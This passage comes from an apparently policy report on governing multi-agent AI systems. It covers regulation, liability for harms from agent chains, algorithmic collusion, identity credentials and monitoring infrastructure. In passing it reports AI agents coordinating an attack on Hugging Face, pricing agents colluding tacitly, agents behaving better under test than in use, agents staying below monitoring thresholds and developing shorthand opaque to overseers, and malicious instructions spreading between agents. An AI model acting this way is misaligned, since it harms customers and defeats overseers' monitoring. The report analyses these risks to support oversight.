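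The Singapore framework also advises testing agents both separately and together, because new risks can emerge when they interact. Testing them together is practical mainly for an organisation that owns them all. The framework suggests giving each agent its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) comes from Australia's cyber security agency and its counterparts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand. It treats agents mainly as a security problem and recommends starting with low-risk tasks and giving agents as little access as possible. It also warns that connections between agents can let a failure in one part of an organisation's systems spread to others.

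The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started work on the connections between agents. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public which security threats are specific to systems of several agents. The next month it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry standards and open protocols so that agents can work together securely. Another NIST project covers how to identify agents and verify what they are allowed to do.

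NIST standards are voluntary, but a large customer can require them in its contracts. If enough companies adopt the same method of identifying agents, a shop could check a stranger's agent before dealing with it. Such a standard would work between organisations with no common owner. The Singapore framework and the Five Eyes advice cannot achieve this because they improve each organisation separately.

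### The AI companies' own frameworks

Developers of the most capable models publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the precautions they will take if a model has them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covers harmful manipulation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy likewise covers weapons and AI that can automate research.

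The thresholds in these frameworks describe what a developer's own model can do or help someone do. They set no limits for a population of agents, such as on how much the agents collude in a market or how fast an attack spreads.

A developer could test groups of its own agents against its existing thresholds. For example, it could test whether a thousand copies of a model that share a message board can carry out a serious cyberattack, as well as whether a single copy can. The July incident suggests that testing one copy may underestimate what the model can do once customers run it in large numbers.

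Testing with competitors' agents would be harder, because developers would have to give each other access to their models and agree on what to test. A developer also has a weaker incentive to look for harms such as tacit collusion, which may benefit its paying customers while those customers' own customers bear the losses.

Safety frameworks are company policies, but the law has begun to give them some force. The EU's Code requires its signatories to have one, and California requires large developers to publish one and follow it. Both give developers considerable freedom in setting the thresholds. California's law also defines catastrophic risk by the harm from "a single incident" involving a frontier model, which is similar to the assumption that Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticise in the EU.

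### Proposals since July 2026

In response to the Hugging Face incident, US lawmakers proposed that developers be required to build in a "kill switch" to suspend or shut down their models when they face severe risks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Each switch would control one model, but because so many agents share the same few models, a single developer could stop many companies' agents at once.

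The same breadth is a drawback because shutting down a widely used model would also stop agents that were doing nothing wrong, including some that hospitals or banks might depend on. A shutdown would not affect open-weight models that people run on their own computers. The developer would also need to recognise the danger first, which OpenAI was slow to do in July.

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in dangerous fields and security failures, even before anyone is harmed. They would include unreleased models and give agencies the power to investigate. To make reporting less burdensome, they suggest longer deadlines for less urgent incidents and anonymous, combined reports. Combined reports could make patterns across companies easier to see, but if they omit which agents interacted, investigators may be unable to reconstruct how a failure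 spread.

MLex reports that lawmakers and legal experts in Europe are debating whether to extend the AI Act to risks from models still in testing. Uuk describes an open letter in which three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers call for full enforcement of the existing rules. The signatories also want the EU to check developers' claims, such as those about test results, because many of the strictest duties rely on developers' own declarations. These changes would improve oversight of individual developers.

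In November, the EU's advisory forum on the AI Act discussed whether its future advice should cover agents or AI companions. This early discussion did not produce a proposed rule for interactions between agents.

| Instrument | What it regulates | Legal force | Treatment of interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk rules | One AI system, through its provider and deployers | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers must consider how their own system interacts with others |
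| EU AI Act: Article 73 | Serious incidents involving "an AI system" | Binding, but probably covers no products until December 2027 | None in the Act's definition; the draft guidance quotes a broader OECD definition |
| EU AI Act: systemic-risk rules | One general-purpose model and its provider | Binding since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | No specific rule |
| EU Code of Practice | One provider's models | Voluntary way to show compliance | Lists collusion, conflict and miscoordination as tendencies of a model |
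| California, New York and Illinois reporting laws | One frontier developer and its models | State law | No specific category |
| Singapore framework | An organisation's agents | Voluntary | Advises testing agents together |
| Five Eyes guidance | An organisation's use of agents | Voluntary | Warns that failures can spread between connected agents |
| NIST agent standards work | Protocols, security and agent identity | Voluntary; in development | Directly concerned with connections between agents |
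| Company safety frameworks | One developer's models | Company policy, with some legal backing | No thresholds for populations of agents |

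## Who is liable when harm comes from many agents?

People harmed in ways that no safety rule covers can still sue for compensation. Liability law determines who has to pay them, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to prevent harm. This works best when one company has clearly done something wrong.

Suppose a customer on holiday asks company X's agent to have a medicine delivered from home. The medicine spoils after 24 hours outside a fridge. X collects the parcel, and its agent hires company Y's agent to arrange long-distance transport. Y's agent calls company Z's agent to arrange delivery to the hotel. Each company built and runs its own agent, and all three agents follow the same rule, that a refrigerated medicine may spend at most ten hours outside a fridge in that company's care. Each company keeps the medicine outside a fridge for nine hours, so it has spoiled by the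 time it arrives, after 27 hours. The customer takes it, falls ill and spends a week in hospital, at a cost of $30,000.

No agent malfunctioned, and ten hours looks cautious for a medicine that lasts 24. If any one of the companies had taken five hours instead of nine, the medicine would have been safe.

The customer could first look at the contract with X, which may promise that parcels arrive in usable condition. But companies often limit such promises in their terms, and if someone else had taken the medicine, that person would have had no contract with X.

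### Three doctrines and the facts they need

Anita Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in June 2026, considers a similar chain of three companies. She argues that each of the usual legal doctrines depends on something such a chain may lack.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective product, often even if the manufacturer was careful. None of the three agents looks defective alone, so the customer might argue that the combination was the product. Courts have rules for products that contain other companies' parts, but those rules assume that somebody chose the parts in advance. Nobody at X chose Y or Z. X's agent picked Y's agent when the order came in, and Y's agent picked Z's. Srinivasan thinks a court would have to decide whether X "assembled" the product. The court could reasonably find that it did, because X chose to let its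 agent do the choosing, but X would then be liable for parts it never had a chance to inspect.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, should make the customer's argument easier. It treats software as a product, and courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it.

The customer could instead compare X's agent to an employee, since employers are usually liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. Srinivasan objects that this requires someone who authorised the agent's actions, and nobody at X authorised the hiring of Z. But under the ordinary test, an employer can be liable for an act it never authorised if the act was part of the job. The customer has two bigger problems. The employer is liable only if the employee did something wrong, and X's agent kept to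 a sensible limit. Employers are also generally not liable for independent contractors, and Y and Z are more like contractors than employees.

Joint liability, which applies when several parties together cause one injury, fits the case best. But the customer has to show what each company contributed, and knows only that the medicine was warm for too long. If nobody recorded when the parcel changed hands, the customer cannot tell whether each company took nine hours or Y alone took 20 and broke its own rule. X may not be able to help, because it may not know that Z was involved.

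Even perfect records would not settle every case. If a fourth company had also taken nine hours, each could say that its own delay made no difference, as each owner could when six agents fish the lake. Courts can avoid this problem by asking whether each delay was a substantial factor in the harm, but the answer may depend on where the customer sues. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that tort law, which covers most injury claims, varies across the United States.

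### What California's AB 316 settles

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (California Civil Code, section 1714.46). X therefore cannot escape liability by saying that its agent hired Y without asking anyone.

That excuse was already weak. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *AB 316* (2025), reported no known case of a defendant using it successfully. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, the airline similarly argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. Under UK consumer law, a business is responsible if an AI agent it uses does something illegal, according to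 *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

AB 316 removes a defence but does not give the customer a new claim. The customer still has to show that somebody was careless or that a product was defective. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Legislators made this explicit after the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce warned that courts might exclude such evidence. X can therefore argue that it could not have foreseen Z's involvement, and that Y should have asked how long the medicine had been warm. Y can blame X for not disclosing this, and Z can blame both.

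Srinivasan complains that AB 316 does not specify which of the three companies can no longer use the excuse. On the most natural reading, none of them can, at least for their own agents. It is less clear whether X "used" Z's agent, which X had never heard of. AB 316 also gives courts no formula for dividing the $30,000.

### Responsibility without knowledge or control

Arguments about what X could have foreseen are hard to settle because no company saw the whole chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, examine this problem in the EU AI Act and in the regulation of online platforms, personal data and financial services. They argue that regulation holds companies responsible on the assumption that they know the risks of their activities and can control them.

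An AI supply chain, such as the one behind HubSpot's Breeze, separates knowledge of a model's weaknesses from responsibility for the harm they cause. If a bank uses an agent that runs on another company's model, the model's developer knows its weaknesses but the bank may not, partly because suppliers keep them confidential. Yet most regulation holds the bank responsible.

Companies also have a reason to avoid careful monitoring. Reed and colleagues point out that it produces evidence that a company knew about a problem, and that evidence gathered for one regulator can reveal breaches of another's rules. Similarly, if X recorded every handover, its records could help the customer sue it.

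Reed and colleagues would keep the company that uses the AI primarily responsible, but extend some duties to its suppliers and require much more information sharing. As a provisional standard, they suggest that an AI system should do at least as well as a person would in the same situation.

This standard could decide the medicine case. An experienced dispatcher who received a refrigerated medicine would probably ask how long it had been out of the fridge. Y's and Z's agents did not ask, so they fell below the standard even though they worked as designed. Some harms that involve no malfunction may therefore be ordinary carelessness. But the standard does not help when a person would have done the same as the agent.

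### Why tacit collusion is the hard case

A petrol station owner who stops cutting prices because rivals match every cut has usually done nothing illegal. Competition law generally prohibits agreements between competitors, not high prices. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing* explains that parallel pricing is not enough to prove a violation of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, without an agreement or other evidence of coordination. The rule makes sense because sellers have to watch each other's prices to compete, and a court could hardly order them to stop.

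Experiments have shown that pricing agents can keep prices high without any agreement. Complete records would supply the missing facts in the medicine case, but here they would not help the customers who overpay. They might only prove that the two pricing agents never communicated, which would help to clear both sellers.

Liability is clearer when competitors share information or a plan. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) describes a plainly illegal agreement between two poster sellers, who used software to avoid undercutting each other on Amazon. Competitors can also break the law by passing confidential data through a shared tool. US renters accused landlords of doing this through RealPage, whose software recommends rents. According to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025* (2026), a court approved settlements in October 2026 worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and property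 managers, who deny wrongdoing.

Several US states have passed laws aimed at shared pricing software. The National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* covers California and Connecticut, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) covers New York and New Jersey.

| State | What the law restricts | Status in late 2026 |
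|---|---|---|
| California | In any industry, shared pricing algorithms that use competitors' data, if there is an agreement or coercion | In force since January 2026 |
| Connecticut | Software that uses competitors' nonpublic data to advise on rents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Helping landlords agree not to compete; setting rents on the advice of coordinating software | In force since December 2025, but a court has stopped the attorney general from enforcing the second part |
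| New Jersey | Services that use competitors' nonpublic data to coordinate rents, including by facilitating parallel pricing | Takes effect in July 2027 |

California's law, AB 325, has the widest scope. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data, even public data, to influence prices. That definition might cover two sellers whose agents run on the same language model. But a claimant must also show an agreement or coercion. According to the California Legislature's analysis, *AB 325* (2025), the law does not affect businesses' own proprietary pricing tools.

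AB 325 also lets a claimant start a case by alleging facts that make a conspiracy plausible, without ruling out independent action. This may change little, because most California courts already used that standard, according to Brumfield's *California Trains Its Sights On Algorithmic Collusion* (2026). A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for companies from $1 million to $6 million per violation, as Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing Risk* reports.

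The New York case could limit such laws elsewhere. On 29 September 2026 a federal judge held that RealPage's recommendations are commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects, and that the state had probably restricted too much of it. The law did not distinguish between public and nonpublic data. The judge called the decision a "close call" (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test*, 2026). New York has asked the court to reconsider, which RealPage opposes (Monterose, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*, 2026). The reasoning may not apply to an agent that sets prices itself, because it does not recommend anything.

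New Jersey's law comes closest to covering tacit collusion, because a service can break it by facilitating parallel pricing without an agreement. But the law covers only rented homes, and only when a service coordinates the pricing, so two landlords with unrelated agents would probably fall outside it.

European Union law has a similar limit. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company may in principle use its own pricing tool with public data, according to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2023). A shared tool is riskier. In the Eturas case, travel agencies used a booking platform that capped their discounts. The EU's highest court ruled that the agencies could be liable if they knew about the cap and did not distance themselves from it, according to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence And Anticompetitive Agreements In EU Law*. A 2023 submission to the OECD says that tacit collusion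 can occasionally count as an abuse when companies dominate a market together.

Mexico's competition authority is considering whether software providers should be liable for negligently failing to prevent collusion, even when nobody intended to collude, according to Baker McKenzie's *Global antitrust enforcement priorities*. This would remove the need to prove a conspiracy, but a court would still have to decide what a careful provider should have done. If two sellers used different providers, each provider could argue that its software was harmless on its own.

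The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can act more directly. It can investigate a whole market and may be able to remedy coordination without establishing whether the companies reached an understanding. For example, it might change how quickly sellers can see each other's prices. This would treat coordination as a problem with the market rather than one company's offence, but customers who had already overpaid would not get their money back.

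### Records, strict liability and shared funds

For harms like the spoiled medicine, Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record of every handover between agents and a verifiable identity that links each agent to its developer. Such records would show who did what, but they probably have to be mandatory, since companies can benefit from not knowing. Legislators would still have to decide how to divide the cost.

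Srinivasan lists three options. Under joint and several liability, the customer could collect the full $30,000 from any one of the companies, which would then have to recover the others' shares from them. Under proportional liability, each might owe $10,000, and if Z were bankrupt the customer would get only $20,000. Legislators could also have courts presume that the developer of the agent that organised the work is mainly responsible unless the developer proves otherwise. This would suit the customer, who has dealt only with X.

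Strict liability for deployers would go further, making X pay whenever its agent helped to cause harm, however careful X had been. Suppose one delivery in 10,000 ends in a $30,000 injury, an average cost of $3 per delivery. If X has to pay all of it, X gains from any precaution that prevents the injuries for less than $3 per delivery. If X pays only a third, preventing the injuries saves it only $1, so it will reject a precaution that costs $2 even though the precaution would prevent $3 of harm. Y and Z could offer to share the cost of the precaution, but only if they know they will be working with X.

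A compensation fund could pay the customer without finding out which agent was at fault. In this example, a levy of $3 per delivery would cover all the injuries. In the UK, the Motor Insurers' Bureau similarly compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. A fund would be most useful when the responsible company has disappeared or cannot pay. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* lists ensuring that money is available among the conditions that law needs to work when agents act. But a careful company would pay the same levy as a careless one unless the fund charged careless companies more, and to do that it would need the same records as a court.

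### Could the group itself be responsible?

The philosopher Christian List helped develop the idea of group agency, that some collectives, such as companies and states, are agents in their own right. In a conversation published by Franklin and Rachman as *Q&A* (2026), List says that to count as an agent, a group must have some representation of its surroundings, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue them. A crowd moving through a public space does not meet these conditions.

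List discusses responsibility gaps, where a harm occurs but nobody can trace it to a particular person. Corporate liability fills some of these gaps, because a company can owe compensation even when none of its employees is individually liable. List suggests using corporate liability as a template for AI.

Few of the cases so far fit the template well. Two rival sellers' agents have conflicting goals and resemble the crowd. The three delivery agents shared a goal, but no part of the group tracked how long the medicine had been warm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face come closer, since hundreds of them pursued a common aim through a shared message board. But they all belonged to OpenAI, so a court could find someone responsible without treating the group as a separate agent.

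It is also unclear how to punish such a group. A court can take a company's assets, but a group of agents has none unless the law makes somebody provide them. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes an article arguing that nonhuman legal persons, from corporations to rivers, have always worked through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. A group of agents would need such a person, and money to pay claims. If it had both, the customer could get compensation even if philosophers disagreed about whether the group was an agent.

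List proposed that regulators should require autonomous systems in high-stakes settings to be capable of moral judgement, with liability transferred to someone else as a backup. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that the moral requirement is too demanding, and that the transfers would work only by applying principles of group responsibility that are already independently justified.

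### Could strict liability replace interaction rules?

If every company had to pay for the harm its agents helped cause, companies might write the interaction rules themselves. X would hire only agents that record how long a medicine has been out of the fridge, and its insurer might insist on this. There is some evidence that pressure on one company can spread to its suppliers. The UK's financial regulator requires firms to make sure their IT suppliers disclose serious problems and give access to data. Reed and colleagues report that suppliers responded by offering contract terms designed for financial firms.

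This could work well when a few identifiable companies deal with each other repeatedly and a failure causes an injury large enough to sue over, but much less well for tacit collusion. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but a court would still have to decide what counts as harm. To do that, it would have to estimate the price that competition would have produced and charge sellers for exceeding it, which comes close to setting prices.

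Small losses are also hard to recover. If 100,000 customers each overpay by $2, sellers gain $200,000, but nobody will go to court over $2. Customers can sue as a group, but this is expensive. In the RealPage settlements, lawyers' fees alone were about $120 million, a third of the total.

Strict liability also has little effect on a company that cannot pay. If Z has only $5,000, it can lose no more than that, whether it injures one customer or a hundred. An anonymous operator may have nothing to fear. X would then bear the whole loss and might deal only with large, well-known companies, which would shut out small ones whose agents are just as safe.

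X would do better if it could check any agent's owner and insurance before hiring it. Strict liability gives X a reason to want a system for these checks but no power to make others join it. If few agents carry credentials X can check, X has to turn down most of the agents it meets or accept risks it cannot measure.

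## What could rules for interactions consist of?

A company that deals with a stranger's agent needs a way to check who is behind it and a remedy if the deal goes wrong. Most proposed rules for interactions would provide one of these.

Reid and colleagues describe a company that wants to buy server hardware. It sends a procurement agent to an online marketplace, where each supplier has an agent of its own, and authorises it to spend up to $20,000. Server maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over a few days. Partway through, the manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit, say at $16,000, and the supplier sets the servers aside.

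A better-built agent would have checked again. But the supplier has now acted on the order, so the buyer can no longer correct the mistake alone.

### Finding a supplier

The procurement agent first has to find suppliers' agents. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), every agent publishes an agent card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. The procurement agent reads the cards, picks suppliers that sell servers and sends them requests in a common format. Without such a standard, engineers would have to write new software for each pair of companies.

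According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations support A2A, and Huawei uses it to connect Celia, the assistant built into its phones, to agents inside apps. This shows that companies want a common standard, but not that A2A has made any transaction safer.

Since version 1.0, released in March 2026, a supplier can sign its card cryptographically. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can verify it, so a fraudster can't easily pass off a forged card as the supplier's. The signature does not show that the supplier is honest. Lin (2026), in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, points out that a card does not itself authorise anything, and that each operator still has to check credentials and choose which cards to trust. According to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations,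 Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), work to bring together the various agent registries was still on the project's roadmap in April.

Agents also pick up tools, such as a program that compares server prices, from public directories. Research by the UK's AI Security Institute, cited by Reid and colleagues, found that the share of tools offered through the Model Context Protocol with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% to 62% in about a year. An attacker who slips a malicious update into a popular tool can reach agents at dozens of otherwise unrelated companies. If publishers sign each release, an agent can at least check where a tool came from before using it.

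### Checking identity and authority

Next, the supplier's agent has to establish who the procurement agent works for. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this link identity binding. Someone verifies the identity of a person or company and ties it to the agent or its actions. The link need not be public. A car's number plate doesn't display the owner's name, but the authorities can look it up. A trusted intermediary could hold the names of agents' owners in the same way and release them only when somebody has a legal claim.

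A verifiable credential, which is a signed digital statement, can carry such information. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how three parties would use one. A marketplace could issue the procurement agent a credential stating that its owner has completed 40 purchases. The agent stores the credential and shows it to the supplier's agent, which checks the signature and accepts the statement if it trusts the marketplace.

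The technical standards for this are mature, but Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted issuer of credentials for agents. Nobody has built an agent equivalent of Let's Encrypt, the free automated service that made certificates for secure connections almost universal on websites.

A credential is also only as reliable as the checks behind it. Chan and colleagues recount that TRUSTe, later renamed TrustArc, certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking anything. A 2009 study by Edelman found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. This is probably because dishonest sites had the most to gain from being certified.

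The supplier also needs to know that the agent is allowed to spend the money. The Agent Payments Protocol, which more than 60 organisations support, handles authorisation for purchases by agents. A compatible shopping protocol can use it to capture cryptographic evidence that the user consented. In the server purchase, this evidence could hurt the buyer, because it would prove that the company authorised $20,000 but, unless it had an expiry time, would not show that the manager had since changed the limit.

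A supplier that knows the buyer can pay $20,000 has little reason to accept $16,000, so showing it the full limit would be a mistake. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, lets the agent prove it may spend at least $16,000 without revealing its full limit.

Many agents will carry no credentials. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing them through the vendor that runs them. An investigator plants a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where the suspect agent will read it. The vendor then searches its records for the text to find the customer responsible. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when the owner was not trying to hide. For owners who were trying to hide, the researchers put the signal in the meaning of the text, so that it survived paraphrasing and filtering it out made the agent worse at its own task. The method needs no advance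 registration, but it needs a vendor with records to search, so it would probably not work on an open-weight model running on its owner's computer.

### Confirming the deal and waiting

Reid and colleagues recommend that both agents issue a structured statement of the terms before either side is bound. This catches misunderstandings. For example, unless the marketplace has defined "delivery", one agent might take it to mean arrival at the buyer's building and the other might take it to mean leaving the warehouse.

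Matching statements would not catch the wrong limit, though, because both agents agree that the price is $16,000. The procurement agent also has to look up its limit again or ask the manager. A marketplace could enforce this by refusing any order without an authorisation issued in the last few minutes. The procurement agent would then find the $10,000 limit and stop, whether or not its developer had thought of the problem.

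With a cooling-off period, the deal becomes final only after, say, 48 hours, so the manager has another chance to see the order and cancel it. The manager can also catch mistakes that no automatic check would find, such as a wrong limit that they never corrected. This only helps if someone looks at the orders.

The delay forces the supplier to hold the servers for two days without knowing whether it has sold them. Buyers' agents could also abuse the delay by ordering from five suppliers and cancelling four. A cancellation fee would discourage this while still letting the manager avoid a $6,000 overspend.

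### Shared records and reversal

If the manager notices only after the deal is final, the companies have to establish what happened. The buyer's records show when the limit changed, and the supplier's show when its agent accepted the order. Neither company can see the other's records, and each could alter its own.

Reid and colleagues propose joining them in a shared log, in which each company signs the entries for its own agents. Each entry can contain a digital fingerprint of the one before it, which makes tampering visible because a changed entry no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. A signature stops a company from later denying that it made an entry, but does not prove that the entry is true. Here the log would probably favour the supplier, because it would show that the buyer's own agent had relied on an outdated limit.

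The marketplace's rules might still let the buyer return the servers. Chan and colleagues call any way of voiding or undoing an agent's actions a rollback. Banks already void fraudulent payments, and US law lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges. Doing the same for agents would mean handling far more requests and extending reversal to areas where it doesn't exist yet.

Easy reversal could make owners careless, since another party would pay for their agents' mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest making owners pay an insurance premium or part of each loss. Some actions cannot be reversed. If the procurement agent mentioned an unannounced data centre while haggling, a refund would not make that information secret again.

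### How false identities defeat reputation

The procurement agent could avoid some disputes by choosing suppliers with good records. A reputation system collects reports about how past deals went and shares them with future customers, but it works only if a single party cannot pose as many different parties.

Suppose a supplier's agent has 20 honest reviews, of which 4 are good and 16 are bad. The supplier registers 180 more agents, and each leaves one good review. The share of good reviews rises from 20% to 92%. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. The defence is to tie every agent to a verified principal. The system can then trace all 180 reviews to the supplier and discard them.

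False identities also help agents escape a bad record. An agent that has cheated its customers can register under a new name and start again. The system could treat every newcomer as untrusted, but that would punish honest ones too.

Identity binding is harder to apply than it sounds, because one person can own many companies. Proof of personhood aims to give each person only one credential. Tomašev and colleagues mention BrightID, which relies on people's connections to others it has already verified, and Worldcoin, which scans the iris. But some sellers already hire people to write false product reviews, and they could also hire people to lend their credentials. An attacker might also take over other owners' agents and use their real identities.

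Another defence is to make each identity expensive. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents deposit a bond before taking on important tasks and lose it if an independent overseer finds malice or negligence. If every agent that wanted to leave reviews had to deposit $500, the supplier's 180 false reviewers would tie up $90,000, but honest small firms would find the deposit hardest to afford.

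Even a reputation system without false identities can mislead. An agent might behave well in 50 small deals and then cheat in a large one. Reid and colleagues also cite evidence that language models give too much weight to praise when they pass on and summarise what others say about an agent. Early projects exist, including a registry with reputation signals at MIT's Project NANDA, but Reid and colleagues know of no working system that both resists Sybil attacks and corrects for this bias.

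### Why cancelling a credential is hard

When an agent turns out to be dishonest, or someone steals its credential, the issuer needs to cancel the credential. But the issuer of a decentralised credential doesn't know who will check it next, so it can't reliably warn them. The server purchase had the same problem on a small scale, because the manager changed the limit but the change never reached the agent.

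Current systems mostly limit the harm from stolen credentials by making credentials expire quickly. If a credential lasts 24 hours and a thief steals it at a random moment, the thief can use it for 12 hours on average. Cutting its life to one hour reduces that to 30 minutes. But an issuer with a million agents would then have to renew 24 million credentials a day, and honest agents would have to stop work whenever the issuer went offline. Reid and colleagues note that frequent renewal is poorly suited to long-running agents.

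The supplier's agent could instead ask the issuer before each deal whether the credential is still valid. This is practical in a marketplace whose owner issues all the credentials. On the open internet, it would require every issuer to be reachable at all times and might let issuers see whom each agent deals with.

### Testing agents together

A marketplace operator can know the identity of every agent and still not know how the agents will behave together. In joint testing, several organisations run their agents in one simulated environment, where the results are recorded and shared. The operator of a marketplace with 40 sellers could test all their pricing agents together on simulated customers to see whether prices rise. The operator could also compromise one agent to see whether malicious instructions spread to the rest.

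The marketplace only has to test the group of agents that will actually trade there, not every possible group. This avoids much of the guesswork in testing an agent against invented partners. Pricing experiments support the idea, since the same model behaved differently with different competitors, but the researchers controlled all the agents. Teams are working on environments that would accept agents from independent companies, but the methods are still at the research stage.

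Test results can quickly go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a reservation-booking agent that passes a test alongside a handful of others, then six months later competes with dozens for scarce slots. Some companies may also enter an agent that behaves better in the test than it will in the market. One example is enough to show that an agent can collude, but an agent that passes every test might still be able to.

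### Watching who influences whom

Population-level monitoring means checking many agents for patterns that no single operator can see. A marketplace might check for prices that move together, or for bids that always support each other.

Tomašev and colleagues propose mapping interactions as a network. In a simple version, the operator draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first agent's actions help predict what the second does next. A dense cluster of arrows could mean that some sellers are coordinating, or that a group of agents is developing abilities that its members lack individually. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, such a map might have shown hundreds of supposedly separate agents forming one group.

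The map would also contain false arrows. Two sellers may raise their prices an hour apart because both buy from the same wholesaler. Among 40 sellers there are 1,560 possible arrows, so a test with a false alarm rate of 1% would produce about 16 false arrows even if no seller influenced another. An investigator would have to treat the map as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

Agents may also learn to stay just below a known threshold. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want to keep the exact triggers secret from participants, as in some financial audits. But secrecy makes it harder for an honest seller to understand or contest a suspension.

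Monitoring depends on individual agents writing messages that people can read, but agents that work together for a long time may develop a shorthand that people cannot follow. An overseer could require a plain-language explanation with each message, though the explanation might not match the agent's real reasons.

A platform can already monitor its own market. On the open internet, nobody can see all the agents, and Reid and colleagues found that the infrastructure to monitor them does not exist.

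### Stopping the whole system

Monitoring is most useful when somebody can act on what it reveals. On the lake described earlier, a harbour authority could use a circuit breaker that closes the lake the moment the stock falls to 50 tonnes. The remaining fish would then double to 100 tonnes by the next month however many agents there are, which a fixed limit on each agent can't ensure. The agents might race to catch as much as possible before the closure, so the authority might also want to divide the 50-tonne catch between them in advance.

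Circuit breakers for agents could work in stages. Tomašev and colleagues would start by slowing particular agents or charging them more for each transaction, and pause all non-essential activity only if that fails. Triggers might include a sudden rise in transactions or one group taking an unusual share of resources. Activity would resume once overseers had understood and contained the problem.

Either the agents have to cooperate, or the operator has to control something they need, as the harbour authority controls the lake. Stopping an agent is also not enough if it has handed parts of its task to helpers on other platforms, because somebody has to keep track of those helpers and stop them too.

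A circuit breaker that covers several platforms is only a proposal so far. If one marketplace halts and its competitor doesn't, agents can move to the competitor and continue there. Reid and colleagues report that no standards body has brought the operators together to solve this, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone's business.

### What simulations suggest

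Financial markets have long used circuit breakers, but for AI agents most of the evidence comes from simulations. Aiersilan and Savitt built a simulation called SWARM, in which they can switch on transaction taxes, random audits, circuit breakers and other rules. In the main experiments, they repeated each of seven scenarios five times with simple scripted agents, some honest and others opportunistic, deceptive or hostile.

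The total benefit to the agents was more than 40% lower in the market with strict rules than in the baseline market, and the strict market was no safer. But the strict market also had a hostile agent and different payoffs, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules.

Another experiment changed one setting at a time. Making agents pay for more of the harm they caused lowered the total benefit from +262 to −67, while the average harmfulness of the deals stayed the same. This is probably because scripted agents don't change their behaviour when it becomes expensive, so the charge took money from them without preventing any harm. When the system could adapt which deals it accepted, a similar charge reduced harm and raised the total benefit. A very sensitive circuit breaker also destroyed much of the market's value, and a moderate setting did better.

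We can learn little from these results about the right tax or threshold for real agents. But they suggest that a rule that works through incentives needs agents, or owners, who respond to them, while a rule that physically blocks an action does not. In the simulated market of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, enforcement worked and a written ban didn't, which also supports this.

| Mechanism | Status in late 2026 | Evidence that it works | What each agent has to do |
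|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery through A2A | In use | Wide adoption, but no safety results | Publish a card and read others' cards |
| Identity tied to a principal | Specified, but without a widely trusted issuer | Similar certificates work for websites | Carry a credential and protect its key |
| Confirming terms and authority | Payment protocols in use; a fresh check before each deal is proposed | Little beyond worked examples | Recheck its limit before committing |
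| Cooling-off and reversal | In use for some human purchases; proposed for agents | Experience with bank and card payments | Wait, and keep track of what it has done |
| Shared signed logs | Proposed between companies | The cryptography works; the joined system is untried | Record its actions in a standard form |
| Reputation | Early projects | Weak against false identities | Keep one identity and report bad deals |
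| Joint testing | Research environments | Experiments show that partners change behaviour | Behave in the test as it would in use |
| Population-level monitoring | Possible on one platform; proposed for the open internet | Mostly theory | Communicate in a form people can read |
| Circuit breakers across platforms | Proposed | Simulations and financial markets | Stop on command, along with its helpers |

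### The agent infrastructure design

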